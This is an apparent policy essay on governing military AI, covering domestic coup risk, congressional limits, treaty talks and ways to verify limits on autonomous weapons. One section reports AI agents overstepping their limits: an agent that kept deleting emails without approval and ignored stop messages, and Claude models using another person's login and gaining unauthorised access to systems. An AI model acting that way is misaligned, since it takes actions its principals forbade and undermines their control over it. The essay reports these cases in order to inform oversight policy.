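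Soldiers are an unreliable safeguard, however. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but other commanders obeyed. Soldiers also carry out most coups. A democracy might be safer with machines that reliably refused to take part in one.

Machines are also far from replacing an army. Drones still need people to arm, repair and transport them, and the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* notes that Pentagon strategy documents describe AI as supporting personnel, not replacing them. An American president could not carry out a coup with the drones of 2026, but Congress would find it easier to set rules now than after a president had an army of machines.

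Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that military AI follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. Independent experts would check it for secret loyalties, and the government would buy from several suppliers so that no single company's software ran most of the force. Amodei has a similar aim in proposing that autonomous weapons respond to court orders and legislation.

These safeguards are hardest to design for cases where the president and the courts disagree about what is lawful. In June 2025 President Trump sent marines and National Guard troops to Los Angeles over the governor's objection. In September, after most of the troops had left, a federal judge ruled that the government had broken a law against using the military as police. The government appealed. A machine in the same position would have to either follow the president's view of the law until the judge ruled or make its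 own legal judgement.

Giving more people the power to stop a weapon also gives an enemy more stop orders to fake. This is a serious drawback in a war overseas, but a much smaller one at home, where a foreign invasion is unlikely. Congress could therefore require many people, from more than one branch of government, to approve the use of armed autonomous systems inside the United States, with little loss of military strength.

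A supplier that on its own built such refusals into its models might face the same treatment as Anthropic. Michael cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails" when he argued for the supply-chain label. Refusals would probably last longer if the law required every supplier to include them.

### What Congress could do

The Senate's version of the yearly defence bill would write some limits on military AI into law. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, it would forbid the military from using AI to decide on a nuclear launch or to track people and groups in the United States whom the Constitution protects. The military could not use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon would also have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its safety testing. As of June, the bill had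 not reached the Senate floor.

NOTUS adds that the bill does not explain in detail what human judgment would involve. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a framework that tries to define it by requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and that the system record how it selected its targets. These features would help investigators after a mistake but would not give a hurried operator more time to think.

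Congress has some bargaining power because the Pentagon wants funding from it and a law to establish the Autonomous Warfare Command. Legislators could ask for limits on domestic use in return.

Legislators also need to understand what the Pentagon is doing. Michael has described using AI to draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to Fortune (2026). Congress required about 1,400 reports from the Pentagon in 2020, up from 500 in 2000. If each took 200 hours, writing them would occupy about 140 people full-time, so AI could save a lot of staff time. But an official who spends 200 hours on a report may discover a problem that a model would leave out, and legislators cannot ask good questions about a problem nobody in the Pentagon has noticed.

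Supporters of American leadership can fairly point out that a judge ruled against the Pentagon, auditors published its failings and senators drafted limits on its weapons. China has no independent courts or legislature that could do the same. This supports the claim that the United States is the safer holder of military AI. But most of the current limits on American military AI are policies that the president or the defence secretary can change alone, so they offer the least protection against those two officials, who are best placed to misuse it.

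### Is delay riskier than imperfect alignment?

Even if a government obeys its courts, it must also be able to control its weapons. Hegseth accepts imperfect alignment in his strategy because he thinks delay is more dangerous. He is right that delay can lead to deaths, and armies also learn from using a weapon, as Russia and Ukraine have done.

But AI agents still do things nobody asked them to. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, told an agent to suggest emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It began deleting emails anyway and kept going when she sent messages telling it to stop, so she had to run to the computer and end the program. She thought it had lost her original instruction when it compressed a long conversation to save space.

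In the same month Anthropic described a test in which its model Claude Opus 4.6 lacked the login it needed for a task. The model found and used someone else's login instead of asking for one. In July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

These agents were doing office work, programming and tests, and none of them controlled a weapon. The evidence is much more relevant to Agent Network, the Pentagon's project to plan and carry out attacks with AI agents, than to a program that only recognises tanks and cannot search for a password. An instruction such as "wait for approval" is a poor safeguard if the agent can forget it. The Pentagon could instead build weapons that physically cannot fire without a separate signal from a person.

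Testing is slow because it takes many trials to show that failures are rare. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure. Hegseth wants new commercial models in military hands within 30 days of their release, so testers would have to run 100 trials a day without a failure. That may be possible in a simulator, but hardly with live weapons. Testers would also have to start again with each new version, because it may behave differently, as the Pentagon assumed in its case against Anthropic.

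A fault in one model can also appear in every machine that uses it. If one soldier in 1,000 mistakes an ambulance for an army truck, the others may stop him, but 1,000 drones running the same software may all make the same mistake.

The balance between speed and reliability depends on the system. If AI proposed 13,000 targets, Maven's total in Iran, and 2% of them were wrong, there would be 260 mistakes, some of which people would catch. Three months of testing that halved the error rate would prevent 130 of them. During a war, three months without the system might lead to more deaths than those mistakes would. In peacetime the same delay would usually do much less harm, and for an AI that orders spare parts the Pentagon could reasonably skip most of the wait.

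## Can rival powers agree on limits and check them?

Congress and the courts can limit what the Pentagon does with AI, but they have no power over Chinese or Russian weapons. Only an agreement could limit all three countries. Rivals who distrust each other would have to accept its terms, and for any weapon worth cheating over, each would want a way to detect violations by the others.

### The Geneva talks

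The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons such as landmines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one can block a new rule. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted them to start negotiating binding rules by the end of 2026.

The members met in Geneva that November for a review conference. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a treaty. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

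According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the draft proposal still said at about 2:00 on the last night that countries would "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 they were gone. The members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and to decide later whether it will be binding. Løvold's publisher campaigns for a treaty, but Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports the same outcome.

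Under the old mandate, quoted in a United Nations (2025) document, a group of experts was to produce "a set of elements of an instrument". The new mandate goes slightly further and covers the instrument itself, but any member can still block the result.

The United States prefers voluntary guidelines. Russia argues that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. China's position is less clear. In 2018 it told members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that hardly any weapon would qualify. One of its criteria was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started, so the ban would not cover a drone that its operator could shut off.

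Supporters of a treaty could write one without the great powers, as other governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. Members of that treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. But Bjertén and Varella (2025) report in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* that by late 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had begun to withdraw, and Ukraine had suspended its obligations. All six border Russia. Their decisions support NSCAI's warning that a ban restrains only those who obey it, though the treaty had by then lasted more than 25 years.

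### Votes at the United Nations

General Assembly resolutions aren't binding, but they show where countries stand. The committee votes in the table are from the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament.

| Subject of the resolution | Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Assembly, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Autonomous weapons | Assembly, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
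| Autonomous weapons | Committee, 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |
| Military AI in general | Committee, 2025 | 163 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in nuclear command systems | Committee, 2025 | 115 | 8 | 44 |

Support for rules on autonomous weapons has barely changed, but the American position has. In 2024 only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted no, according to a United Nations press release. In October 2026 the United States and Israel joined them in voting no, but China did not (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

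The United States also voted for the resolution on military AI in 2024 and against it in 2025. In its official explanation, it said it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The resolution only arranged a three-day discussion. Governments held the discussion in Geneva in June 2026 without the United States, according to Klare (2026).

### Voluntary promises

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible military AI, which produce declarations instead of treaties. More than 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a modest "call to action" in The Hague in February 2023. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 61 countries endorsed a more detailed document, including the United States but not China. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United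 States nor China did.

The United States announced its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the summit in The Hague. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. They promise to review the legality of AI weapons, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems throughout their working lives and make sure people can switch off a system that misbehaves. The declaration is not binding, and nobody checks whether its supporters keep their promises. It is useful because smaller countries without rules of their own can copy it. But because mostly American allies have endorsed it, it does little to reassure the United States and China about each other.

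### Trump and Xi

The Trump administration refuses to discuss military AI at the United Nations but has been willing to discuss it with China. In September 2026 President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two governments would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

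A communication channel between rival powers is useful only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister declined the US defence secretary's request for a call.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the fuller quotation in Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026), he made the narrower statement that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

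The understanding between Trump and Xi would probably rule out an AI that started a war by itself. It might not rule out a swarm that chose its own targets after a general had ordered the attack, because a person would have made the major decision. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a week after the two leaders reached the understanding, neither government had explained how it would work. They could easily add to it by publishing the same text in both languages, which would at least show whether they believe they agreed to the same thing.

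### Pledges about nuclear launches

The clearest promises concern nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use them. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has not joined either commitment.

The 2022 pledge covers information as well as the order to fire, so it could apply to an early-warning system, whereas the pledge by Biden and Xi covers only the decision to fire. A country could keep the second pledge while AI detected the attack, chose the targets and recommended a response, leaving the president a few minutes to say yes or no. Neither pledge specifies how much time or independent information a person needs to be in control.

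An early version of the American Political Declaration also contained the 2022 promise, but the final version of November 2023 left it out. Two years later the United States, Britain, France and Russia all voted against Mexico's resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. Three of those four had already promised human control, so agreement on the principle does not guarantee agreement on a UN text. At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries in the treaty that bans nuclear weapons urged every nuclear power to keep its weapons under human control. All nine nuclear powers had boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

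Nobody can verify these pledges, and they do not reassure the leaders most tempted to break them, who fear losing their whole arsenal in a surprise attack.

### Why autonomy is hard to inspect

An inspector can count missiles but can't tell from the outside whether a drone is autonomous. A remotely piloted drone already has a camera, a radio and a processor, so with different software it may be able to choose its own targets.

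Inspectors could instead check the software, without having to read it. A computer can reduce any program to a short code called a hash, which changes if anybody alters the program. If the hash of a drone's software matched that of an approved version, the drone would be running approved software.

Inspectors would not need to check every drone. If 1% of a country's drones carried forbidden software, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that did. But an army with a day's warning could load the approved version onto all its drones and put the forbidden one back after the inspectors left.

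An army could also obey the treaty for years while keeping autonomous software on a server, then install it on the first day of a war. Rivals would have almost no warning, whereas missiles take months or years to build, which gives rivals time to notice and respond.

### Four ways to check

Rival powers could agree to limit how they use AI weapons without limiting which ones they own. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 did this for chemical weapons, and the armies of the Second World War mostly did not use gas against each other in battle, although several had large stocks. Fear of retaliation probably mattered more than the law. A limit on use needs no inspections in peacetime, but somebody has to prove a violation after it happens.

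Limits on autonomous weapons are difficult to check. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya had hunted down retreating fighters, and that the drones could attack without a data link to an operator. Nobody has publicly established whether a person chose the targets, and a wrecked drone looks the same whether or not someone did.

Records could help settle disputes over whether an attack was autonomous. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies record the evidence that a person authorised each attack and immediately send an international body a hash of the recording, which is a short code computed from the file. If an army were later accused of an autonomous strike, it would have to produce the recording, and the hash would reveal any edits. The army could keep most of its secrets because nobody can reconstruct a recording from its hash.

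Even a genuine recording may show very little. It could prove that an officer pressed a button without showing that the officer looked at the target first. An army could also fail to record an attack at all, or fake the button press before calculating the hash. Test records, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues would leave to each government, have a similar problem. A country could show its rivals good results for one version of a weapon and then send another into battle.

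A third proposal is to watch the data centres where companies and governments train the most capable AI. A large data centre is hard to hide, since it can use as much electricity as a city. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips save occasional snapshots of whatever model they are training. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips and check the snapshots against the owner's account of what it had trained. If 1% of the chips had taken part in a secret project, a sample of 300 would again have a 95% chance of including at least one.

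Inspectors can only sample chips they know about, so they would need a register that starts at the factory. They would also have trouble telling a military model from a civilian one during training, because a model that writes good software can also find flaws in enemy software. Once somebody has trained a model, copies can run elsewhere. Like controls on chips, monitoring data centres could therefore help to control superintelligence but would do little to limit drones.

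Aarne and Petrie propose hardware-enabled guarantees, which would build the checks into the chip. The chip could, for example, be unusable for training runs above an agreed size. This would solve the problem of changes after an inspection, because the chip would still enforce the rule after the inspectors left.

But the owner of a chip can open, study and attack it in private for years. Most chips already in use lack such a device, so they would escape the rules until they wore out. A chip can also measure how much computing it does far more easily than it can detect what the computing is for, because the calculations that find a tank in a photograph are much the same as those that find a tractor.

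### Missiles and germs

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors watched the destruction, and for 13 years they stayed at the gates of a missile factory in each country to check what came out.

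Nobody could easily tell from outside whether a missile carried a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so the negotiators banned both kinds. The equivalent for AI would be to ban every attack drone, including those that people fly by remote control. That would be easier to check than a ban on autonomy, but Ukraine, Russia, the United States and China could hardly accept it.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. An anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 raised suspicion abroad, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat and did not admit the truth until 1992.

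| | INF Treaty | Biological Weapons Convention | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count what matters? | Yes | No | Large data centres, yes; software, no |
| Do civilians use the same technology? | Hardly at all | Yes | Yes |
| How fast could a cheat build up? | Months or years | Weeks or months | Years for a data centre, minutes for a software update |
| How useful did armies think the weapon was? | Useful, but each side feared the other's | Doubtful to the Americans, useful to the Soviets | Very useful |

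Limits on AI in drones and targeting systems would be harder to check than limits on missiles, much as limits on biological weapons are. They would also be harder to agree on, because armies badly want AI, whereas the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 partly because it saw little military use for them. The data centres that train the most capable models are closer to missiles in how easily they can be checked, so a treaty on superintelligence might be easier to verify than one on autonomous drones, if governments could agree to it.

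The INF Treaty did not last either. Its factory inspections ended in 2001, the United States later accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile, and both countries left in 2019. The treaty still removed a whole class of nuclear missiles from Europe for about three decades.

### Would limits on attack be easier?

Countries that won't give up military AI might still limit the systems that frighten their neighbours most. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe did something similar. NATO and the Soviet bloc set equal limits on five types of weapon that an army would need for a surprise invasion: tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. They listed these types instead of trying to define an offensive weapon. Members later removed more than 50,000 of these weapons. The treaty did not limit mines or most air defences.

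A modern version could exempt interceptors and limit the range of attack drones. Inspectors could check range by examining engines, wings and fuel, without needing to see any software. Taiwan could defend its beaches with drones that fly 100 kilometres, which is too short a range to cross the strait, about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point.

Range limits have weaknesses too. A mechanic can extend a drone's range by fitting a bigger fuel tank, and a ship can carry short-range drones across the strait, as trucks carried them close to Russian air bases for Ukraine's raid. Ukraine relies on long-range drones to hit Russian refineries, so the limit would also deprive a defender of one of its best weapons.

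Equal limits on numbers would suit the United States better than many supporters of dominance might expect, because China can build far more drones. For the same reason, China would gain little from such limits unless it got something in return, perhaps an American promise to keep Golden Dome too small to threaten China's nuclear deterrent. Such an agreement would limit the weapon each side fears most, and inspectors could count large drones and orbiting interceptors more easily than they could check code.

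Limits on attack are therefore probably easier to agree on than a general ban, but they still depend on politics. NATO and the Soviet bloc discussed troop cuts in Central Europe from 1973 to 1989 without result. The 1990 treaty took only 20 months, because Mikhail Gorbachev had decided that the Soviet Union no longer needed an army able to overrun Western Europe.
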